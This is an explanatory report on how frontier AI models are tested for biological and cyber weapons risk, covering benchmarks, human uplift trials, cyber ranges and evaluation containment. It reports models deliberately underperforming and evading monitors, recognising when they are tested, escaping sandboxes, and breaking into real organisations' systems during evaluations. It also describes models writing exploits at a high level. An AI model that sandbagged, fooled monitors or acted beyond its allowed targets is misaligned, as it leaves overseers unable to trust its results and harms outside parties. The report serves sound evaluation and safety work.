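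Evaluators may lose confidence in their evidence before anyone settles the question. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

Many of these findings come from alignment tests, which check how a model behaves rather than what it can do. In a test of ability, recognizing the test does not lower a model's score unless the model also holds back. Any capable model could tell, for example, that a multiple-choice question about a laboratory protocol comes from a test.

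### Underperforming on purpose

Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues at AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether evaluators would notice it. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to do worse on certain tests than they could. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which two. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one underperforming model and wrongly flagging all three normal ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, slightly fewer than coin tosses would get on average.

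Training on a single correct answer to a test question was enough to restore full performance in a model that had been hiding its ability. But the same training sometimes improved normal models too, so it was an unreliable way to tell which models were hiding ability.

That hardly matters to a developer deciding whether to escalate, who needs to know how well the model can do. If one training example raises a normal model's score, the original score was also too low. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a short-term measure.

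The method may not work as well outside the contest. The researchers trained their models to underperform, and they caution that this underperformance may be easier to remove than sandbagging that arises from a model's own goals or reasoning. Both underperforming models came from the same base model, and the tests had clear right answers. Training on examples from tests where the model was already doing its best didn't help, so evaluators need correct examples for each kind of task.

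In the contest, those examples came from a stronger model. The developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to draw on, so it would have to ask experts to write the examples. For a task such as finding an unknown software flaw, the experts may not know the correct answer.

Evaluators may still come to depend on this method as other checks weaken. One such check is to read a model's written reasoning for signs that it is holding back. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra could underperform in evaluations without its monitors noticing. This finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and the company found Astra better aligned overall than its predecessor. OpenAI has therefore shown that Astra can sandbag, but not that it tends to. Even so, innocent-looking reasoning is now weaker evidence that a model tried its best.

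### Faulty and exhausted tests

Sometimes a model gives the right answer and the test marks it wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark in which models fix faults in real software. OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had flawed test cases that rejected correct solutions. The 138 problems make up 27.6% of the benchmark, so at least 16% of all its problems are faulty, and a model that solved every problem correctly might score only 84%.

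OpenAI also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data, which raises their scores. Because there are errors in both directions, a developer can't tell from the score alone whether it is too high or too low. This matters for safety screening because the Frontier Model Forum names SWE-bench, on which this benchmark is based, as a common test of autonomous abilities.

Evaluators can also make mistakes with a sound test. OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench results 19 days after publishing them because it had misconfigured the evaluation. Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 83.97% to 83.73% after finding more cases where the model had reached an answer by an unintended route.

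Neither mistake concerned a dangerous ability, but a similar one in a biology screen could let a dangerous model through. A developer has little incentive to recheck a result that allows it to launch on time. A good precaution is to have people inspect the questions that strong models keep failing, as OpenAI did, because a fault that rejects correct answers is likely to show up there.

A benchmark can also become too easy. Once every new model scores above the alert threshold, they all go on to deep evaluation, so the test misses no dangerous models but saves no expert time. The benchmark is more dangerous when developers use it to compare models. If a new model and an old one both score 98%, the developer may clear the new one based on the old one's safety record, even if the new model is far better at harder tasks.

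In May 2026, AISI reported that some of the latest models were at the limit of what its suite of short cyber tasks could measure. Without the suite's cap of 2.5 million tokens, the models succeeded so often that AISI could no longer calculate how long a task they could complete. The cap kept results comparable across models, but those results understated what the models could do. Such results are acceptable in a chart of progress, but a developer that needs an alert threshold should write harder tasks. It should also run the old and new tests on the same models for a while, so that it can choose a new threshold before the old one becomes useless.

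### Uneven ability

Leading indicators, such as Microsoft's, work only if general scores predict scores in the dangerous domain. The Frontier Model Forum recommends general tests that correlate strongly with specialised abilities, but warns that a model can improve in a narrow, risky area without doing better overall.

The evidence suggests that general progress helps predict whether a domain score will rise, but is less useful for predicting how much. McFadyen and colleagues compared successive generations of models on six benchmarks and found that newer models could solve more tasks on all six. The estimated effect was largest in advanced mathematics and cyber and smallest on SWE-Bench Pro. A developer that used SWE-Bench Pro as its general indicator would have had little warning of the improvement in cyber. The comparison is imperfect because the cyber tests covered a partly different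 set of models.

How closely the scores need to be related depends on how near a model is to the threshold. Suppose that general and biology scores are normally distributed across models, with a correlation of 0.9. The developer escalates any model whose general score is at least one standard deviation above average. A model is dangerous if its biology score is at least 1.5 standard deviations above average. (These figures are invented.)

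A model with an average general score then has only a 0.03% chance of being dangerous. A model that scores 0.9 standard deviations above average, which is just below the level that triggers escalation, has about a 6% chance, well over the 1.25% cut-off. If the correlation is 0.7, even a model with an average score has a 1.8% chance.

General benchmarks can therefore clear models that are far below the threshold, if the correlation is high. Models closer to the threshold and models trained on specialised data need a separate screening test in each harm domain. Developers that have tested many models could calculate the correlation from their own records and publish it.

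### When a low score is a reason to test further

Refusals, broken tools and deliberate underperformance tend to make a model score lower than expected from its other results. The Frontier Model Forum says that an unexpectedly low score may call for more thorough testing, because it can indicate a faulty evaluation or a model that is deliberately underperforming.

A developer can turn this into a trigger by predicting the score before running the test. Suppose it expects the successor to Heron, the fictitious model from earlier, to score between 62% and 74% on the biology benchmark, but the model scores 50%. That is below the alert threshold of 55%, so the model passes if the threshold is the only rule. If the developer also investigates any score below the predicted range, its evaluators must explain the 12-point shortfall before accepting the pass.

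When a model scores low, developers can first check whether it refused questions, ran out of tokens or lost access to a tool. If none of these happened, they can train a copy of the model on a few correct examples and repeat the test. If the score stays low, the model is more likely to lack the ability being tested, though an expert should confirm this before the developers rely on the result.

Evaluators should apply this rule to the whole benchmark, because scores on single tasks often drop. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. The rule will miss errors that affect every model alike. If a developer has always used too small a token budget, its prediction will be too low, and the new model's score will look normal.

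## Deeper testing for biological and chemical weapons risk

In biology, developers can choose from tests ranging from inexpensive multiple-choice questions to expensive laboratory trials that last for weeks. Tests at the two ends of this range can produce very different results.

### From exam questions to laboratory trials

Evaluators usually begin by testing knowledge and laboratory procedure, for example with ProtocolQA, a benchmark of faulty laboratory protocols. They then give harder questions to any model whose score falls within the safety margin.

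One test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of expert-written virology questions with images. Experts average 22.1%, and Anthropic treats any score at or above that as notable. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 56%, and the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 scored 47%.

Anthropic also gives its models two long virology tasks, in which an AI agent must plan a process with many stages. It counts a score above 0.80 as notable. Mythos 5 scored 0.91 on one task and 0.77 on the other, where an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had scored 0.81. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers and often skipped small steps that the scoring guide rewards, and did not think the model's ability had declined. A strict cut-off of 0.80 on that task would have flagged the older model but not the newer one.

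In expert red-teaming, specialists try to use the model at every stage of developing a weapon. They rate whether the resulting plan is feasible and how much the model helped compared with what they think a knowledgeable colleague could have told them. If they report that the model supplies expertise that is hard to find, the developer has reason to run a trial, because experts can't easily judge what a novice would manage.

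| Test | What it measures | Baseline | Result that calls for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Correcting a faulty procedure | Experts, 79% | A score within the safety margin |
| VCT | Difficult virology questions | Experts, 22.1% | A score at or above the expert average |
| Long virology tasks | Planning a process with many stages | A preset score of 0.80 | A higher score |
| Expert red-teaming | Help across the whole process | The specialists' own judgement | Help that replaces scarce expertise |
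| Human trial | What people achieve with the model | A group without the model | A clear difference, which goes into the risk estimate |

Chemistry has fewer automated screening tests than biology. All five of the automated evaluations that Anthropic lists for Mythos 5 are biological. For chemical weapons, the company relied on red-teaming and a trial in which seven chemists with PhDs used the model and three had only the internet. With a control group of three, one unusually good or bad chemist could change the result. The chemistry red-teamers also rated the model's help more highly than the typical biology red-teamer did, which makes the shortage of screening tests more concerning.

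### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest public test of whether models help novices in a real laboratory took place in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the final product. Nobody taught the volunteers how to do the tasks, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

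The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and another 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

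Most of the other results favored the group with access to models. This group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also finished that task about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the last four tasks, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of them.

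Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that the models made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62. They put the probability of any improvement at 85.5%.

This doesn't confirm that the models helped, because the interval includes no effect and the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded. But a doubling is also well inside the interval, so a modest effect remains possible. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, they calculated only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would require about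 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as they had.

The trial makes a very large effect unlikely, at least for those models and volunteers. Attackers might get more out of a model than the volunteers, who had four hours of training in using AI. Of the volunteers with models, 40% never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But the trial also removed some obstacles, because it supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, some of them simplified. The researchers caution against using the result as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer models and better tools have appeared since.

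The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, was one of two funders with a seat on the trial's advisory board. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design. The researchers also registered the main measure in advance, which would have made it hard to switch to a more favorable one later.

### What the trial means for benchmark cut-offs

Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their scores on ProtocolQA and VCT, and they note that leading models already outperformed experts on such benchmarks. An alert threshold set at expert performance would therefore have flagged models that had no clear effect on how many novices finished the core tasks.

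That doesn't show that the threshold was too low, because the trial was too small to rule out a doubling, which could matter a great deal if the harm is a pandemic. But it does show that an expert-level score isn't proof of meaningful uplift, so the score is better used as a reason to start a deep evaluation than as a reason to end one.

One explanation for the gap is that experts write the benchmark questions. They know the technical terms and can spot a bad answer, while a novice may not know what to ask. In one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Volunteers with models submitted their first requests sooner than the others, but were no more likely to request the right things. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

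*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should measure what people can do with a model instead of only checking what the model writes. Red-teaming typically ends once the model has produced something harmful, and evaluators rarely find out whether anyone could have used it or could have found the same help with a search engine. The paper recommends comparing at least three conditions: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. Testing the model alone helps show whether people working with it contributed anything or just passed on its answers. Evaluators may have to leave that condition out of laboratory studies, because a model can't do the physical work without robots.

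Their main measure is a ratio, U = performance with the model ÷ performance without it. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, U is infinite, and they would treat this as a sign that the model has given people a new ability. That inference is unreliable in small trials. If the true success rate without a model is 6.6%, as in the laboratory trial, a control group of ten will have no successes about half the time, and a single success in the group using the model would then make U infinite by chance.

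Vaccaro and colleagues also want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, for example a fivefold increase. By that standard, the laboratory trial was fairly reassuring about mid-2025 models, because its upper limit was 2.62. A developer worried about a doubling would have learned little from the same data. Evaluators therefore need to decide before a trial starts how large an effect would matter, and should not report "no significant difference" as if it meant "safe".

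Trials like these take months, and models change faster than that. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to estimate how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then predicting each new model's uplift from its scores. Developers would run another human trial when the prediction passed a preset level, and occasionally as a spot check. This would give the alert threshold an empirical basis, but it requires results from trials of many models with different scores. The laboratory trial alone can't provide those results, because its volunteers could switch freely between models from three companies.

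### From known weapons to novel ones

Anthropic's policy has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons, but no separate one for nuclear weapons. A later section covers this difference in priority. The threshold for known weapons, CB-1, concerns helping people with basic technical training make one. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that the company could not rule out significant uplift for such people and added safeguards as a precaution.

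By June 2026, Anthropic said it would presume Mythos 5 was above the CB-1 threshold unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. Another trial with novices is unlikely to provide that evidence or change the safeguards, so the company now needs to know whether its models help specialists.

The second threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons that could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic considers a model to have reached it if the model would let a well-resourced team design and deploy such a weapon from start to finish, when the team would otherwise have needed to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic defines "well-resourced" as having, for example, millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top programs, and says "a small number" could be hundreds.

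The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. This is sensible because a fixed baseline shows how small improvements add up over several years.

Anthropic adopted this wording in May 2026, shortly before it released Mythos 5. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the earlier version focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and that Anthropic called the change a clarification. The change may have mattered for Mythos 5, which Anthropic thinks can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success. That sounds closer to the old wording than to the new one, which requires the model to replace an expert.

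The company concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. The strongest evidence that the model might have crossed the threshold came from an exercise on a beneficial task, protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists with PhDs, three of them plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists, each worked with a partner skilled in using AI. After 16 hours, two of the three generalist teams had beaten all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Independent experts estimated that the teams' plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

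Anthropic takes the result to suggest that the model canceled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but every team had the model, so the exercise can't show that the specialists would have won without it. The exercise was also so small that, if the two kinds of team were equally good, at least two generalist teams would beat all the specialists one time in five by luck.

The evidence of the model's limits also came mostly from people. Red-teamers found that Mythos 5 recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced ideas they considered new. It made designs more complicated than necessary, and sometimes identified a flaw in a plan but continued with the plan anyway. In a separate trial, five three-person teams used the model to write plans for a catastrophic biological attack, and experts found critical gaps in all of them. Anthropic also gives less weight to strong test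 results because it has found that models tend to do worse in real work, where users often steer them poorly.

For Opus 5.5, released that September, the company relied heavily on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the two models' results differed only modestly, and that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Relying on this comparison is reasonable for a single release, but a series of modest differences can add up, just as small rises in effective compute can.

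The newest model, Mythos 5.2, came out in November 2026, and Anthropic again concluded that it fell short of CB-2. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the system card's account of another 16-hour exercise, which included a task on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No team's report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The tasks differed from those used for Mythos 5, so the 15 days can't be compared with that model's 72.5, and working days saved is a poor measure of progress from one exercise to the next.

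Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict but complained that Anthropic had not explained what higher number would have changed it. The objection is fair, and Anthropic could answer it without a benchmark score. Before the next exercise, it could name a feasibility rating that would count as evidence of crossing the threshold, and commit to explaining any decision to set that evidence aside.

Outside groups help with this testing. Frontier Design, the firm that ran the crop exercise, also tested Opus 5.5 before release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists Frontier Design, METR and the UK AI Security Institute as outside testers of Mythos 5.2. But at Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

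### Whether the tests measure weapons risk

Critics argue that these tests measure something easier than making a weapon. Benchmarks leave out manual skill, and laboratory trials leave out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory. Red-teamers may overrate plans they helped write. For example, those who tested Mythos 5 rated their own scenarios as largely feasible, but the planning trial exposed critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic also acknowledges that it could not check before launch whether its model's biological designs would work.

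Developers can reply that they use most of these tests to rule danger out. Anthropic describes its tests of biological sequence design as "necessary but insufficient" indicators. Developers also cannot ethically run the real experiment, so they have to use a substitute. If it is too easy, they will err on the side of caution.

This was a good defense when leading models failed the tests. Leading models now beat experts on many of the tests, so the developer has few low scores left to use as rule-out evidence. If it then discounts the high scores because real work is harder, the tests can hardly affect its conclusion, and it has to rely on the judgement of a few experts.

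The critics' best evidence also has limits. Hong and colleagues found that benchmarks may overstate how much a model helps novices, but they tested mid-2025 models, and CB-2 concerns well-funded specialists. A specialist can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions. In Anthropic's chemistry tests, people with more expertise benefited more from the model. The gap between benchmarks and real work may therefore be smaller for specialists.

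Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a way to test the harmless tasks that substitute for dangerous ones. Researchers would first show that performance on one harmless task predicts performance on similar harmless tasks, and only then draw conclusions about a dangerous task. The paper's example of a passing standard is that the first task should explain more than 25% of the variation in the others. That could leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained, but developers do not usually publish even this much evidence for their biology tests.

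### Models that design biological sequences

Some biological models learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. A user typically enters a sequence and gets back either a new sequence or a prediction of how the original will behave. Written tests such as VCT and ProtocolQA can't show that such a model is safe. A trial with novices wouldn't show this either, because people usually need training to use the output. The main concern is what the model adds to a specialist's work, which is closer to Anthropic's second threshold than to its first.

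These models therefore need a screening evaluation made of sequence tasks. Anthropic and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics have built two for general models, and evaluators could adapt them. In one, the model predicts which of 1,000 variants of a harmless type of virus shell used in gene therapy will assemble correctly. The sequences are unpublished, so a model can't have memorized the answers.

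The baseline is a simple use of ESM-2, a protein model that anyone can download. Every Claude model tested since Sonnet 4.6 has beaten it. In the other test, models design RNA sequences, and Anthropic compares their results with those of 57 leading people in the field. On average, Mythos 5 did better than three quarters of them.

General models have begun to do some of the work of specialised ones. But beating a simple use of ESM-2 doesn't show that a general model can match a newer design model used by an expert. A developer can't use a general model's safety record to clear a design model, or the reverse.

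For a design model, the most useful comparison is with the public tools that specialists already have. If the model predicts or designs no better than those tools on a range of harmless sequences, it probably adds little. If it does better, experts should examine what it could do with more dangerous sequences. The developer should also check the training data, as METR's template requires, because a test on harmless sequences may not reveal what a model has learned from dangerous ones.

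Evaluators should also test design models together with general ones. Anthropic ran one version of the virus-shell test with ESM-2 available to Claude as a tool, a setup other evaluators could use. In Hong and colleagues' trial, general models often made errors in analyzing sequences. The researchers point to Biomni Lab, a newer system specialised in biology, which makes far fewer of these errors. A general model that can operate a specialised one may therefore help people more than tests of either model alone would suggest.

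## Deeper testing for cyberattack risk

Evaluators can watch a model carry out a whole cyberattack on a practice network, whereas in biology they use harmless substitutes to estimate what a model could help someone do in a laboratory. Cyber testing usually begins with security puzzles, moves on to known flaws in real software and to simulated networks, and ends with supervised attacks on products that people use.

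### Why puzzles stopped being informative

AISI sorts its capture-the-flag puzzles and similar short tasks by the experience they require, from some technical background to more than ten years in cybersecurity. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports a success rate on apprentice-level tasks of under 9% in 2023 and around 50% in 2025. No model could complete any expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

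Each puzzle tests one skill at a time, so these tasks were useful mainly for ruling out risk, and they lost that use when the leading models stopped failing them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May 2026, Mythos Preview was solving the suite's six longest tasks on every attempt. Each would take an expert an estimated eight hours or more. OpenAI has retired its own capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench, another early cyber benchmark, for the same reason.

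Puzzles can still help screen weaker models, though perhaps not for long. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, the strongest freely downloadable model AISI had tested, did about as well on these tasks as the best models released four months earlier.

### Known flaws in real software

The next tests use real programs. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives the flawed code, a short description of the problem and the official fix. It then has to write an exploit, which is a program that uses the flaw to take control. The model earns credit for partial progress, so evaluators can see how far it got.

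Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. OpenAI suspected the score was inflated, because Astra might have read about old flaws during training. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI then built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

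Finding a flaw is often the hardest part of an attack, and a benchmark of known flaws doesn't test it. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench does, with 22 challenges that almost all involve flaws that weren't publicly known. Astra solved 10 and Sol solved one.

### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model has to link many steps into a complete attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it.

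Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. In April 2026, Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and succeeded in nine attempts between them, the later one would do at least this much better by luck about 18% of the time. But the later version also finished AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Together, the results suggest that the model really improved between versions.

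Repeating the test is affordable once the range exists. An attempt with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, so ten attempts would cost about $850. When AISI compares models, it treats its ranges as weaker evidence than its larger suite of short tasks because it has so few ranges. A model can also get stuck on something that has little to do with what the range is meant to test. The Cooling Tower range is about industrial equipment, but in April Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office systems that come first.

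The ranges are easier than a real target. The attack starts with the model already inside the network, and the designers have planted flaws for it to find. There are no active defenders or defensive software, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The lack of a penalty matters a lot when a model succeeds only some of the time. A model with a 30% success rate has a 97% chance of finishing at least once in ten attempts. On a defended network, the first failure might alert the staff, who could then close the route. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had gained access.

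### A hardened range

AISI then built Zero Energy, a range with stronger protections and no planted route. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate areas for office work, administration and research, and automatic protection on its machines. The model starts with a connection to the network but no password, and has to obtain the credentials of the research area's main administrator.

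On December 1, 2026, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The models did their own security research, including experiments on the protected services, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges.

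The range still had no security team, human or AI. AISI had turned off some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying the results did not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

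AISI, however, called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Better tools, a larger budget or a person guiding the models could improve their performance. Both views can be true because the test may understate what the models can do and still make a break-in look easier than it would be at a well-run company.

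AISI's Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure, and was solved the first time AISI used it. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and later models beat that trend. Even at the February rate, that length would have slightly more than doubled while AISI was building the range. Evaluators therefore need to design new tests to be much too hard for the best current model, or the tests may be too easy by the time they are finished.

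### Trials with people

Human trials have been less informative in cyber than in biology. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) set 157 participants hacking challenges, including three complete attacks, and gave half the participants access to leading 2025 models. On the easiest attack, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical skills. Most estimates for complete attacks were not statistically significant.

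Almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI, so the trial could hardly have detected a difference on those attacks. Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, but an attacker with an unrestricted model would not face refusals. The trial ended in January 2026, before Mythos Preview or Astra came out. If a model can finish an attack alone, a novice may need to do little more than get access to the model, connect it to a target and state the goal. Trials are still useful for learning how much a skilled person adds, which AISI did not measure in Zero Energy.

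### Supervised attacks on real products

In the last kind of test, the model attacks current software in a laboratory, and nobody knows beforehand whether a usable flaw exists. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and a protected operating system, along with standard research tools. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas.

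After 29 hours, Astra had an exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier meant to confine harmful code. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, and it did so in another 12 hours. An automated scorer might have accepted the first result, so the expert checking made the evidence much stronger. On the operating system, Astra took no more than 12 hours to find a way to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

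The security company Irregular ran its own tests for OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, grouped by how hard Irregular expected them to be.

| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide to how hard a challenge is for a model. The bottom row is more important. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and one of Astra's browser exploits worked only because the testers had switched off the sandbox.

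OpenAI's experts saw Astra defeat that kind of protection. Their set-up let up to 64 subagents work on the problem together, which may explain some of the difference. The two groups may also have meant different things by "hardened". Publishing the budget and the list of active protections would help readers compare such results, although OpenAI has good reason to withhold product names until the makers have fixed the flaws.

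### How OpenAI escalated Astra

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cyber if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise new kinds of attack on hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for Astra. It based this on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations, which showed significant advances in coding and cybersecurity. The announcement included no scores, so outsiders could not tell what result had led to the decision.

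In response, OpenAI isolated test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work that did not meet its new security requirements. If OpenAI had waited for a firm answer, it would have been building Astra without protections the model might already have needed.

OpenAI cited three results to support its September 1 finding that Astra met the threshold: the perfect ExploitBench score, the results on newer flaws, and the expert-led attacks on the browser and operating system. The attacks were the strongest evidence because Astra both found the flaws and built working exploits against protected products. But OpenAI's experts described success against only two such products, and the threshold refers to "many" systems, so OpenAI had to judge that Astra's ability would carry over to others.

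This evidence mainly concerned the condition about unknown flaws. Three months later, Zero Energy came closer to testing the condition about complete attacks, because AISI gave the models an objective without telling them how to reach it. It supports OpenAI's decision, with the caveat that nobody was defending the network.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3 but initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and planned to widen access for defenders later. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI warned the safeguards might slow or stop harmless tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

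### When a test reaches real targets

Evaluators often switch off a model's cyber safeguards, tell it to break into computers and run it thousands of times. If the test environment is not properly sealed, the model may attack someone outside it. In 2026, this happened at three organisations that test models.

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July had first used an unknown flaw to leave their isolated test environment. The news led Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organisations.

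Those models had not needed to break out, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had left them with internet access. Anthropic had told them they had none. In one scenario, the made-up target shared its name with a real company. The models mostly assumed what they found was part of the exercise. The newest of the three stopped when it realised its target was real, while the oldest continued.

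The earliest incident dated from April, so the problem went unnoticed for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected anything either. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, which sounds rare, but at that rate a batch of 10,000 runs would have about a 35% chance of causing at least one such incident. (This is a rough figure, since four of the six runs came from the same scenario.)

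AISI had its own incident between July 25 and 28. In 10 of 122 runs of a cyber evaluation, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organisations. AISI attributed 17 of them to Claude Mythos 5 and two to Sol, and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Willison's *Incident Report* (2026) quotes AISI's finding that the agents' attempts failed and caused no harm it knew of. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the activity was more severe than AISI had anticipated.

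In this case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. That can make an evaluation more realistic, since real attackers use the internet, but it also removes the main barrier between the model and people and systems outside the test.

### Containment as a condition and a cost

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day it began its review and found the first signs of trouble. Internal tests restarted after a brief pause. External tests of unreleased models stayed paused for longer, but had resumed by August 31, when Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out the conditions:

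- Tests run by default in a hardened sandbox with no internet access, and evaluators check the seal before every evaluation.
- Evaluators first ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.
- They confirm that each challenge can be solved, because an agent that is stuck on an impossible task may look for another way to finish it.
- The prompt states which targets are allowed, and phrases limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" remains clear even if someone has left a connection open.
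- A monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends any run that goes out of bounds.

A high screening score calls for a deep evaluation, but it is also evidence that the model might escape from one. Evaluators should therefore use the score to decide how strong the containment must be, and should have it in place before they begin. Sandbox Bench's targets resemble software that OpenAI uses internally, so Astra's 10 successes show which programs to strengthen. They do not mean that Astra could escape, because OpenAI has further barriers behind those programs.

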